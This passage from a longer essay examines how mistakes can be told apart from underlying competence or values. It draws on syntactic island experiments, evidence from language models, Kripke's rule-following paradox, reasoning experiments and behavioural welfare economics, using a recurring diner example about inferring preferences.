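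In the first experiment, 142 participants rated sentences from 1 to 7. They also heard the same eight words in ten different orders and tried to write down each list in order. All four island types produced a clear effect, but memory scores explained at most 6% of the variation in its size (a correlation of about 0.24). In the second experiment, people rated each sentence in proportion to a reference sentence. They also took a second memory test, in which they pressed a button when a letter matched the one shown a certain number of letters earlier. Memory scores explained at most 4% of the variation. For the "worry if" type, the island effect increased with scores on one memory test and decreased with scores on the other. Sprouse and colleagues concluded that limited processing resources probably don't cause island effects.

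Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012), in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments?*, replied that the data partly supported the memory explanation, since three of the four island types in the first experiment showed a statistically significant relation in the predicted direction. They also objected that the memory tests measured the wrong thing, and that the sentences may have been too hard for anyone's memory, in which case differences in memory wouldn't show up in the ratings.

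The three significant results are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Aldosari, they appear only when people whose island effect came out negative are left out. With everyone included, only one of the four was significant, and the second experiment didn't confirm the pattern. The small percentages aren't decisive either, because a poor measure of memory would produce a weak correlation even if memory were the entire cause.

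Aldosari tried to meet the objections by making the sentences easier. He gave each question a context with an introductory statement and replaced "what" with a more specific phrase such as "which keys". He also measured memory with a harder task that combined remembering with arithmetic. Among 82 native speakers and 72 Saudi learners of English, he found no relation between memory and island effects. Pham, Covey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the relationship between individual differences and island sensitivity*, tested another 102 native speakers with two more memory tasks and a test of attention, and also found no relation.

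These later studies answer the complaint about which tests to use. They don't fully answer *Misapplying working-memory tests*, a second reply by Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag that applies the same method to centre-embedding. Nearly everyone agrees that sentences with several centre-embedded clauses are grammatical but overload memory. Yet Sprouse had found in 2009 that people with lower memory scores rated these sentences higher. The island study's reasoning would therefore imply that the grammar forbids centre-embedding.

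This is the best argument on their side, and it also damages the standard account of the rat sentence. Checking whether a difficulty matches a separately measured limit fails as a test for a performance error in the textbook case, possibly because the sentences are so hard that nobody's memory is good enough. In their first reply, Hofmeister and colleagues found that a common memory test predicts ratings of moderately difficult sentences but not of extremely difficult ones. A convincing study would first show that its memory test predicts ratings of some hard but grammatical sentences, then use sentences of similar difficulty to test islands. Without that check, a failure to find a relation between memory scores and ratings is weak evidence for a rule of grammar.

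Other experiments avoid the problem because they don't depend on differences between people. Hofmeister and Sag had found that island sentences are easier to read and sound better with "which employee" in place of "who", and argued that a more specific filler is easier to retrieve from memory. Goodall showed in 2015 that this kind of filler improves ordinary long questions by about as much. If island sentences were bad because they overloaded memory, the more specific filler should have improved them more than it improved ordinary questions.

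Colin Phillips found in 2006 that readers look for gaps inside islands when the grammar allows one there. "What did the attempt to repair ultimately damage?" is acceptable, with "what" as the object of both verbs, because a later gap can make one inside the subject acceptable if the first verb has no tense. Phillips gave people sentences that began like "The school superintendent learned which high school students the proposal to expand...". Expanding students makes no sense, so readers who tried to make "students" the object of "expand" should slow down, and they did. They didn't slow down when the sentence had "the proposal that expanded", where a later gap couldn't make the first one acceptable. If islands were unacceptable only because they overwhelmed readers, readers shouldn't have looked for a gap in either version.

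A defender of the memory explanation could say that a tensed verb makes the clause harder to process. But in 2025 Coopmans and colleagues compared islands with rescued gaps and concluded that the complexity of what listeners must track doesn't explain the difference. They favour a mainly syntactic explanation of why rescued gaps are acceptable.

### The dispute since then

Much of the recent argument is about a third explanation, that island sentences sound bad because the speaker treats the same thing as both important and unimportant. A question presents its filler as important, but putting the gap in a part of the sentence that supplies background treats it as unimportant. *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions explain an enduring syntactic puzzle* (2023) tested this idea with 144 basic English sentences of ten types. Two separate measures of how much a clause served as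 background correlated strongly with how bad it sounded to connect a filler to a gap inside that clause.

Two papers from 2025 reach conflicting conclusions about fillers that come from inside a subject, as in "Who do you think the gift from prompted the rumour?" In *Discourse-based constraints on long-distance dependencies generalize across constructions in English and French*, Winckel, Abeillé and colleagues (2025) compared relative clauses with clefts, such as "It was the apple that Mary bought". Of the two, only clefts emphasise the filler, so only clefts should produce a clash. In both languages, they found an island effect in clefts but not in relative clauses. *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025) reports three large studies, one each on questions, relative clauses and sentences that move a topic to the front. It found the effect in all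 three, as a general rule against such connections would predict.

Liu, Winckel and colleagues, in *Structural, functional and processing perspectives on linguistic island effects*, suspect that discourse, frequency and memory will explain nearly every island. They collect acceptable sentences that a simple rule would forbid, such as "What are you working so hard in order to achieve?" They also note that the island effect in the four-sentence design shows that something extra is wrong, but not what causes it. For instance, the longer connection in the island sentence often crosses an additional noun, which could add to the load on memory. Chaves and Francis, in *Long-term effects of repeated exposure to Subject Island constructions*, cite several studies in which people found island sentences more acceptable after reading a number of them. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed, innate prohibition,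 though it is compatible with a learned rule.

Schütze, Sprouse and Caponigro (2015) counter that any account without a syntactic rule must explain why islands differ between languages and why the same islands appear in different constructions. The discourse theory can explain some differences between constructions, but the two 2025 studies conflict on whether the most important of these differences exists.

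The evidence counts fairly strongly against the simplest memory explanation, at least as a complete account, but leaves the choice between syntax and discourse open. If the discourse theory is right, speakers who reject the bad sentence are using what they know about how to present information, and its badness isn't due to a lapse. Hymes would include that knowledge in competence, while Chomsky would keep it apart from grammar. Researchers could therefore settle what causes islands and still disagree about whether they belong to competence or performance.

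### Language models that learn from performance

A language model learns to predict text that people have written, including their slips, so it learns from performance alone. In 2014, Enfield thought that statistical work on large bodies of text already suggested that competence could come from experience with performance. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that language models had shown this, since they write grammatical sentences without innate rules of grammar.

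The linguist Roni Katzir objected that the language models of 2023 didn't separate knowledge from its use. People can often correct a misreading when they have more time, but those models seemed to have no hidden knowledge that more time could reveal. The objection is weaker now because developers build models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often answer better as a result. Researchers can therefore let a model reason at length and see which errors disappear.

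In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reject both the view that language models tell us nothing about human language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. Islands are a useful test of this position, because children hear plenty of grammatical questions but nobody tells them which questions are impossible. Yet they respect some islands by about age three.

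*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that language models have learned many island effects from text. However, Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that models missed known exceptions, including the rescued gaps that Phillips studied. Larger models may have learned these since, but they are trained on far more words than any child hears. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, a roughly human amount, are more relevant to children. In a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, such models failed to learn the "whether" and "worry if" types of island, although the study used a stricter test than earlier ones. So far, the evidence shows that a learner with enormous amounts of text can do without much built-in grammar, but it does not show that a child can.

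Models may also help us understand what islands are. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) found that the information a sentence emphasises predicts GPT-4's judgements of long-distance connections, as it does people's. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies islands inside language models using sentences where the filler comes from only one of two phrases joined by "and". Ross's rule forbids all of these, and Liu and colleagues think that some islands of this kind are the only ones that need a grammatical explanation. Yet when Fergus and colleagues had people rate 46 such verb phrases, the ratings varied by degrees instead of falling into good and bad. A model that reproduces this variation could reflect either a graded grammar or a strict grammar combined with graded difficulties, because people's writing and ratings would look the same in both cases.

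Language models are harder to use as evidence against the distinction itself, because predicting text is different from judging it. A good model should assign some probability to "the key to the cabinets are", since some people write that. In the terms used for the diner, it has learned the policy. To test whether it also distinguishes the mistake from the rule, researchers usually compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the verb, so that differences in length and vocabulary don't affect the result. They choose the pairs and decide beforehand which sentence is correct, relying on the judgements of people who already know English.

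## Whether any fact about a person fixes what counts as a mistake

Linguists who call "the key to the cabinets are" a mistake assume that the speaker was following a rule that requires "is". In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke sets out an argument, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that no fact about a person settles which rule they are following. If the argument is right, no such fact settles when they have made a mistake either.

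### Plus and quus

Suppose the diner has never added a number as large as 57. She now has to add 68 and 57, and she answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

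x quus y = 5 otherwise

All her past sums involved smaller numbers, so her answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and only disputes that she used to mean addition by "plus". The same argument applies to anyone, because everybody has done a finite number of sums and the sceptic can always choose a higher cut-off.

She might reply that she learned a procedure, not a list of answers. To add 68 and 57, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too: she could have always meant something that gives 5 for any heap made by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. Any further instruction she cites will contain words that she has also used only a finite number of times.

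Kripke lets the speaker appeal to any fact, including facts about her mind, and assumes that she remembers everything perfectly. He considers mental images, a special feeling of meaning "plus", and a mechanism in her head that works like an adding machine. A feeling doesn't determine what she should answer. A machine can jam, and whether a jam is a malfunction depends on what the machine is for. After rejecting each candidate, the sceptic concludes that nothing makes it true that she meant addition. Kripke calls the further conclusion, that nobody means anything by their words, "insane and intolerable" and looks for a way to avoid it.

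According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the argument extends to desires, because a desire also divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. If the diner wants fruit, a sceptic can ask what makes this a desire for fruit rather than a desire for fruit until next Tuesday and cake afterwards.

### Being disposed to get it wrong

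The obvious reply is that what she means depends on what she would say as well as what she has said. She was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, which rules out the original quus. The sceptic can respond by moving the cut-off to numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. A worse problem for the reply is that people are also disposed to make mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Smith who always forgets to carry, so he says 19 + 19 is 28. If Smith means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means one for which 28 is the right answer, and he never makes a mistake. To call 28 wrong, we have to assume he means addition. Similarly, if the diner values whatever she is disposed to choose, she values cake when she is tired, and no settled habit of hers could be a mistake.

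Leaving out the answers that people would take back doesn't reliably separate mistakes from correct answers. Smith might withdraw 28 if somebody showed him the missing 1, but Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, points out that some people don't withdraw their wrong answers and others withdraw right ones. Regret about lunch is unreliable evidence for the same reason. The diner may regret the cake the next morning, but a person with anorexia may regret eating a proper meal.

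Kripke also objects that a disposition determines only what she will answer, not what she should answer given what she means. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is. Most accept the weaker claim that words have correct and incorrect uses, which is enough to create the problem with Smith.

### Ideal conditions

On a more careful account, she means whatever function she would compute in ideal conditions, with plenty of memory and no distractions. Chomsky's ideal speaker is a similar idea. The account suggests that the diner values whatever she would choose if nothing interfered.

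Kripke thinks it is circular to define the right answer as the one a person would give in ideal conditions. If ideal conditions are just the ones in which she gives the right answer, we need to know which answer is right before we can identify them. Guardo accepts that this circularity would defeat the definition, but notes that Kripke never proves that a better one is impossible. Kripke says only that a little experimentation will show the attempt to be futile.

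In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) tries to supply the missing argument, although he also defends idealisation against one of Kripke's complaints. Kripke says we have no idea what someone would do with extra brain matter. Boghossian replies that physicists know how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed. But some idealisations alter a thing so much that they no longer tell us about the original. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't show that tortoises can overtake hares. Nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate.

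According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2015 Boghossian thought that idealising a person so that she could add enormous numbers went too far. She might need a brain the size of the universe, which would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. Imagining the diner after a good night's sleep seems a fair idealisation, but imagining the diner with unlimited willpower may be more like making the tortoise bigger and faster.

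Boghossian's main argument is that ideal conditions would have to exclude every false belief that could mislead a person, and there is no end to these. A man who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may think it is a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, that no other birds live nearby, or that the friend who called it one is reliable. We can't describe these beliefs without saying what they are about, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The diner, too, might choose fruit when she is rested because she wrongly believes that the cake contains nuts.

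This is a strong objection to explaining meaning in purely physical terms. A helper has an easier task because it can take the diner's beliefs about nuts for granted, but it still has to decide what counts as interference. Her worries about her weight, for example, count as interference on the cake reading but not on the fruit reading. Using "if nothing interfered" to choose between the two readings is therefore circular.

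Jared Warren's 2020 proposal avoids mentioning right answers. In his normal situations, a person is clear-headed, meaning not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. She means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of these situations and the share of her other answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. This standard would exclude the diner's tired lunches and favour fruit. But she still chooses cake at 20 of every 100 rested lunches, however long anyone watches, so the standard would have to be relaxed to produce any verdict.

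The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person could mean something like quus and repeatedly misapply it. That is far-fetched for arithmetic, but the cake reading gives roughly this explanation of the lunches the diner chooses when rested.

### The same trade as in the planner-reward theorem

The sceptic's method is to change what the person means and then change the account of their errors to compensate. Smith's answers fit all of these:

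| What Smith means by "+" | How he departs from it | Is 28 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | He forgets to carry | Yes |
| Addition without carrying | He doesn't | No |
| Multiplication | He gives the sum without carrying instead of the product | Yes |

Whatever function we suppose a person meant, we can combine it with some account of their errors to produce their answers. This matches Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with the function in place of the reward function and the account of errors in place of the planner. Answering 125 would not rule out quus, because the sceptic can say that the person meant quus and miscalculated.

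The conclusions differ, though, because the theorem is only about what an observer can infer from behaviour. There may still be a fact about what the diner values, and an observer might discover it by looking inside her brain. Kripke's sceptic also considers what is inside her brain, and concludes that there is no fact to discover. He argues by ruling out candidates for the fact, so his argument fails if he has missed a good candidate or dismissed one too quickly.

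Boghossian thinks Kripke dismissed one reply too quickly, namely that meaning something is a basic fact that we can't explain in other terms. Kripke calls this reply desperate because it leaves the fact completely mysterious. Boghossian answers that Kripke gives no independent reason to think such facts impossible. That seems right, but accepting that there is a basic fact about what the diner values doesn't help the helper find out what she values. Crispin Wright's version is more useful, since he suggests that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. The helper could then ask the diner, although someone would have to decide when her judgement is at its best.

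The three readings of the diner are also more believable than quus, and a sensible person might believe any of them. Kripke admits that anyone who sincerely proposed quus would be crazy, and his challenge is to explain what makes the proposal false. A reply could therefore rule out quus for being bizarre without settling which reading of the diner's lunches is right.

### Evolution and natural properties

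Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language, appeals to biological function. In one of her examples, a male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by following a rule: he turns through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. His past flights fit countless other rules, but only this one explains how his ancestors caught mates. A fly that turns the wrong way has therefore made a mistake even if most flies do the same, which gives Millikan's approach an advantage over counting what people usually do.

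Adding 68 and 57 didn't help anyone's ancestors survive, but Millikan argues that learned abilities get their purposes from the general mechanisms that produce them. It's hard to say exactly what those purposes are. A crude version of this account has the unwelcome result that the diner's mistakes were the lunches where she chose fruit, because a taste for sugar and fat presumably helped people survive when food was scarce. A better version would also count purposes she has learned, such as staying healthy, but it would then need a way to rank them against her appetite.

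Boghossian's argument about false beliefs also applies to theories that define ideal conditions as those in which the mind functions as it evolved to, because a mind functioning that way can still mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night. He declines to say whether Millikan's is a theory of this kind.

David Lewis replies in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others. Cases of adding are all alike, but quus treats small numbers differently from large ones. This makes quus, which Lewis calls "worse by a disjunction", less eligible as a meaning. His proposal resembles the preference for simple explanations that failed to pick out the diner's values, but he treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that she means addition, not just as evidence for it. Naturalness is also objective, so it wouldn't depend on the choice of programming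 language.

Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people usually know what they mean without working out which interpretation is most natural.

Lewis's proposal doesn't help much with the lunch example. Always wanting fruit and always wanting cake are equally natural. Wanting fruit when rested and cake when tired is less natural, but that reading has the simplest planner, so the result depends on whether we judge the naturalness of her desires alone or of the whole explanation. Lewis also thought that when we interpret people, we should prefer to attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. To apply this, a helper would need a view about what it is reasonable for her to want, which is a normative assumption of the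 kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Chomsky's reply

Kripke noticed that his argument threatened linguistics. He wrote in a footnote that the idea of competence "needs serious reconsideration" if saying that someone follows a rule neither states a fact nor explains what they do. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky called this the most interesting general criticism of his approach and devoted a chapter to it.

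Chomsky holds that a person's language is a state of their brain, described abstractly, and that what they say is evidence about that state. Linguists go beyond the evidence when they attribute rules to people, as scientists do with any theory. Children's innate assumptions rule out many of the grammars that would fit the same evidence. Someone who says "I want for to do it myself" isn't making a mistake if their dialect works that way.

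Critics of Chomsky object that if competence is whatever the language faculty contains, nobody could be incompetent (*Idiolects*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Chomsky replies that he was using "competence" in a technical sense. He later moved away from the term, partly because it suggests a standard that people can fall short of. He also says that the rules of a person's language imply nothing about how that person ought to speak.

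A sceptic can still ask why a brain state embodies the rule "put the verb before its object" rather than "put the verb before its object, except when talking about books". Scholz argues in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* that Chomsky's answer is inadequate and that the problem exposes an incoherence in generative linguistics. Chomsky's position seems reasonable insofar as he only wants to explain how people speak, because every scientific theory has strange rivals that fit the same data.

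Helping the diner requires more than explaining what she does. On Chomsky's approach, researchers would look for the part of her brain that represents what she values, and would count as mistakes the lunches where something else interfered. But they might find one system that favours fruit and another that favours cake. If rules in the brain imply nothing about what she ought to do, a helper couldn't learn from this discovery which system to serve.

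### Agreement with other people

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about the individual. We can say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her wrong answers aren't as bizarre as saying 5. Smith probably passes, because forgetting to carry is a familiar slip. The practice is useful because anyone buying five apples wants a grocer who adds as they do.

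One objection is that this solution undermines itself, because sentences such as "Smith means addition" also need rules for their correct use, and the sceptic can ask what fixes those rules. Boghossian raises another problem for the stronger view that agreement makes an answer correct. If one person mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 similar people may do so too, and then "horse" would have to mean "horse or cow". The missing-verb illusion is a real example of a mistake that many people share.

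Agreement with other people's choices would be a bad standard for lunch orders, because diners don't need to agree on dessert the way grocers need to agree on sums. If most tired people order cake, the diner's choice of cake when tired would count as correct even if everyone who ordered it wished they hadn't. The standard would also count unusual tastes as mistakes.

Agreement about how to interpret choices is more promising, and it resembles the shared human interpretation that Armstrong wants to give an AI. Most people would say someone who reaches for the sugar but puts salt in her coffee has made a mistake, whatever they take in their own coffee. But they might disagree about whether the diner's worries about her weight are part of what she values.

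## From grammar to values: does the separation carry over to choice?

Linguists call a sentence a slip by comparing it with what the speaker knows about the language. To call the diner's choice of cake a slip in the same way, an observer needs to compare it with something in her that plays the same role as that knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists first argued about extending this method beyond language in the case of reasoning, where people agree about the right answers more often than they do about choices like the diner's.

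### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, but most people choose either A and 3 or A alone. Only five of 128 university students solved a version of the puzzle, as Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*

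The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that such results can't show people to be irrational. On his account, philosophers set the standards of good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, would use the same intuitions in the same way and so arrive at the same principles. If people's competence were different, their intuitions would be different too, and philosophers would have to revise the standards to match. Cohen accepted that people often reason badly, but he thought their errors must all be errors of performance, like slips of the tongue.

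Stich replies that the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. French and English speakers know different rules, which causes linguists no trouble because they don't ask which language is correct. Stich thinks the experiments make it very plausible that people also differ in their competence at reasoning. Cohen's method would then produce several standards, and he would have to say either that each person's standard is right for that person or that the majority's is right for everyone. Both answers could make a foolish way of reasoning correct. For example, a student who comes top in one exam will probably do less well in the next, because a top mark is usually partly due to luck. Most people seem to overlook this effect, and Stich says they are reasoning badly. He would take the standard from experts' considered judgements instead.

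In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, Stein (1994) also finds Cohen's argument appealing at first but unsuccessful. He concludes in *Without Good Reason* that cognitive science, not conceptual analysis, has to settle whether people are rational. The evidence from Wason's puzzle is mixed. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly, which gives Cohen some support because it shows that they can follow this kind of rule in a familiar setting. But many people who have just seen a card break the rule still insist that they didn't need to look at it, whereas a speaker who hears "the key to the cabinets are" repeated slowly will usually correct it.

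Stich's solution is hard to apply to values. A nutritionist knows more than a diner about how cake will affect the diner's health, but has no special knowledge of how much the diner cares about enjoying lunch.

### Using differences between people

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) tested whether errors in reasoning are slips, caused by momentary lapses of attention. If they are, a student who gets one puzzle wrong should be no more likely than anyone else to get the next one wrong. Instead, performance on several quite different puzzles was correlated, typically between 0.25 and 0.40. Performance also correlated with scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, at 0.39 for Wason's puzzle and 0.55 for a combined score on seven other tasks, which over 500 students took. Lapses of attention therefore explain rather little about why students got the puzzles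 wrong.

This doesn't refute all of Cohen's position. Chomsky counts limited memory as part of performance, and Cohen sometimes did the same for reasoning. A student with a poor memory would do badly on many puzzles, which would produce the same correlations. Stanovich and West treat such lasting limits as a separate explanation. They think these limits matter for some tasks, but they also found some students with modest test scores who gave the standard answers. A later summary, *What intelligence tests miss*, puts the correlation between intelligence and many reasoning tasks at about 0.20 to 0.35, which is weak enough that many intelligent people could still reason badly.

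Stanovich and West also used test scores to check the standards themselves. They assumed that people who understand a problem better are more likely to give the correct answer. In one problem, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and then ranked statements about her by probability. About 81% of 150 students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics defend these students by suggesting they took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. But these students averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the others, which Stanovich and West count against the defence.

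A different problem went the other way. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The textbook probability that it was blue is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

but students who relied mainly on the witness had higher test scores than those who gave an answer near 0.41. Stanovich and West take this as a sign that the textbook standard may not be the right one for this problem, as several philosophers had argued.

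Looking at who makes an error is a clever way to get evidence about it, much like comparing memory scores with judgements of island sentences. But many of these puzzles require a willingness to treat a story as an abstract exercise, which also helps on the SAT, so high scorers may agree with the textbook partly because they are good at textbook problems. The method is even less helpful for values. If diners with high test scores ate more fruit, we still wouldn't know whether this diner's choice of cake was a mistake.

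### Subtracting the mistakes

Economists traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences and that satisfying them makes people better off. Experiments on choice made this assumption hard to defend. In one, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups were choosing whether to leave with the mug or the money, but the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers.

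Many economists responded by treating such inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to work out what people would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this approach in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular. Thaler and Sunstein want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In the diner example, those conditions describe a perfect planner, and any difference between it and her real planner counts as error.

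One version of the method is for doctors who have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) propose fitting a model in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. The doctor then removes both effects and uses the corrected model to choose. If the answers suggest that the patient minds losing a year of good health twice as much as they would value gaining one, the corrected model treats the two as equal. That would be an improvement if the patient was reacting to the survey's wording, but a serious error if the patient really does dread getting worse.

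Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose that economists can find mistakes in people's beliefs by making a few assumptions about what those people want. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails three times in a row. A man prefers a bet that pays £10 if the next toss is heads to a lottery with a 60% chance of paying £10. If he only wants the money, he must think heads is more than 60% likely, when the true figure is 50%. An economist can then work out that he would choose the lottery if he believed the true figure, and conclude that he should take it.

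This is a convincing way to identify a mistake because it is hard to believe that he cares about heads for its own sake. But the inference depends on that belief, since his choice would also make sense if he disliked lotteries. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves argue that choices alone can't identify preferences, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) note in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal shows that a modest normative assumption can sometimes be enough. The proposal is less useful for the diner, who may know exactly what fruit and cake will do to her.

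### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell distorts its information and interferes with its decisions. Economists explain the distortions in psychological terms, but they don't explain how the inner agent comes to have complete and consistent preferences. Linguists, by contrast, try to state the rules that make up a speaker's competence.

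Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between fruit and cake in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner might still be influenced by where the cake is. He knows how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the one that catches his eye, and correcting all Joe's mistakes would not reveal any preference between the two that Joe had all along.

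This argument is strong when the options are hard to rank but weaker when one is much better, because few people would expect SuperReasoner to start smoking just because the cigarettes were at the front. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are mistakes by any reasonable standard. Some people overpay for electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and hardly anybody wants to pay more for the same electricity.

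An economist might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which many psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective part evolved later and seems mainly to help when the automatic part gets into difficulty, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. The psychological evidence they discuss doesn't rule out such preferences, but gives little support to the idea that everyone has them.

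*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. An economist could then use consistent preferences as a standard for judging choices without claiming that a consistent agent exists inside anyone's head. Infante and colleagues attack a view that is less careful than Hausman's own, and they acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse it. But an economist couldn't work out what the mug is worth from consistency alone, because someone who always valued it at $3.12 would be as consistent as someone who always valued it at $7.12.

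### Using choices without explaining them

If choices depend on context and a person's welfare doesn't, some choices must be poor guides to welfare. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes economists who respond by looking for preferences that don't depend on context from those who keep consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide.

Bernheim and Rangel take guidance from choices without asking why people make them. Roughly, they say that someone *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Suppose one person gave both median valuations of the mug. She would take the mug over $2 but would take $10 over the mug, however the experimenter put the question. At $5 her answer would depend on whether she was choosing or selling, so by Bernheim and Rangel's standard her choices would give no clear guidance.

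They prove that these comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose the diner unambiguously chose fruit over cake, cake over sorbet, and sorbet over fruit. On a menu with all three, the fruit would rule out the cake, the cake would rule out the sorbet, and the sorbet would rule out the fruit. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts their assumption that people choose something from every menu. The same reasoning applies to any number of options.

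To use this method, an observer must first decide which features of a situation matter to the person's welfare. Bernheim and Rangel call the other features *ancillary conditions*, such as when someone chooses and how the options are presented. They also let the observer leave out choices made in conditions that confuse or manipulate people. For the diner, the result depends on how the observer treats tiredness. The table uses only her usual choices, fruit when rested and cake when tired.

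| How the observer treats tiredness | What a helper learns from her choices |
|---|---|
| It changes what is good for her | Order fruit when she is rested and cake when she is tired |
| It is an ancillary condition | Her choices give no clear guidance |
| It is an ancillary condition that impairs her judgement | Order fruit always |

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the car. Hunger also matters to welfare, in their view, because food is worth more to a hungry person. The diner's tiredness is hard to classify because she is tired both when she orders and when she eats. If a helper ordered for her, she would still be tired while eating, but her tiredness would no longer affect the order.

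Read and van Leeuwen (1998) separated the time of choosing from the time of eating in an experiment on hunger. Workers chose a snack either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungrier, for delivery at one of those two times a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they were choosing late in the afternoon, so their hunger when choosing seems to have affected what they ordered for a week later. If the diner also ordered cake when tired for a lunch at which she expected to be rested, the changing-taste reading would look much less plausible. But as Infante and colleagues point out, the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

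Bernheim and Rangel's method has the great advantage of showing when choices give no answer. It works best if most choices agree, and they argue that useful theories of behaviour usually involve a lot of consistency despite the exceptions. They accept that if inconsistency were common enough, choices might be almost useless as a guide.

### Preferences that people make up as they go

Some experiments suggest that people don't always have a preference before someone asks for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average return. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put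 a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

A *preference reversal* of this kind can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If she owns the riskier bet, she will swap it for the safer one, sell that for $3.50, and buy the riskier one back for $5. She ends up with the bet she started with and $1.50 less. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted when they used real money and tested several alternative explanations.

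This probably happens because people pay more attention to the amount they could win when setting a price, and more to the chance of winning when choosing. Neither is obviously a mistake. We would infer that a person prefers the safer bet if we treated her price as the mistake, and the riskier bet if we treated her choice as the mistake. She may also have had no settled preference between the bets until Lichtenstein and Slovic asked her to choose or set a price.

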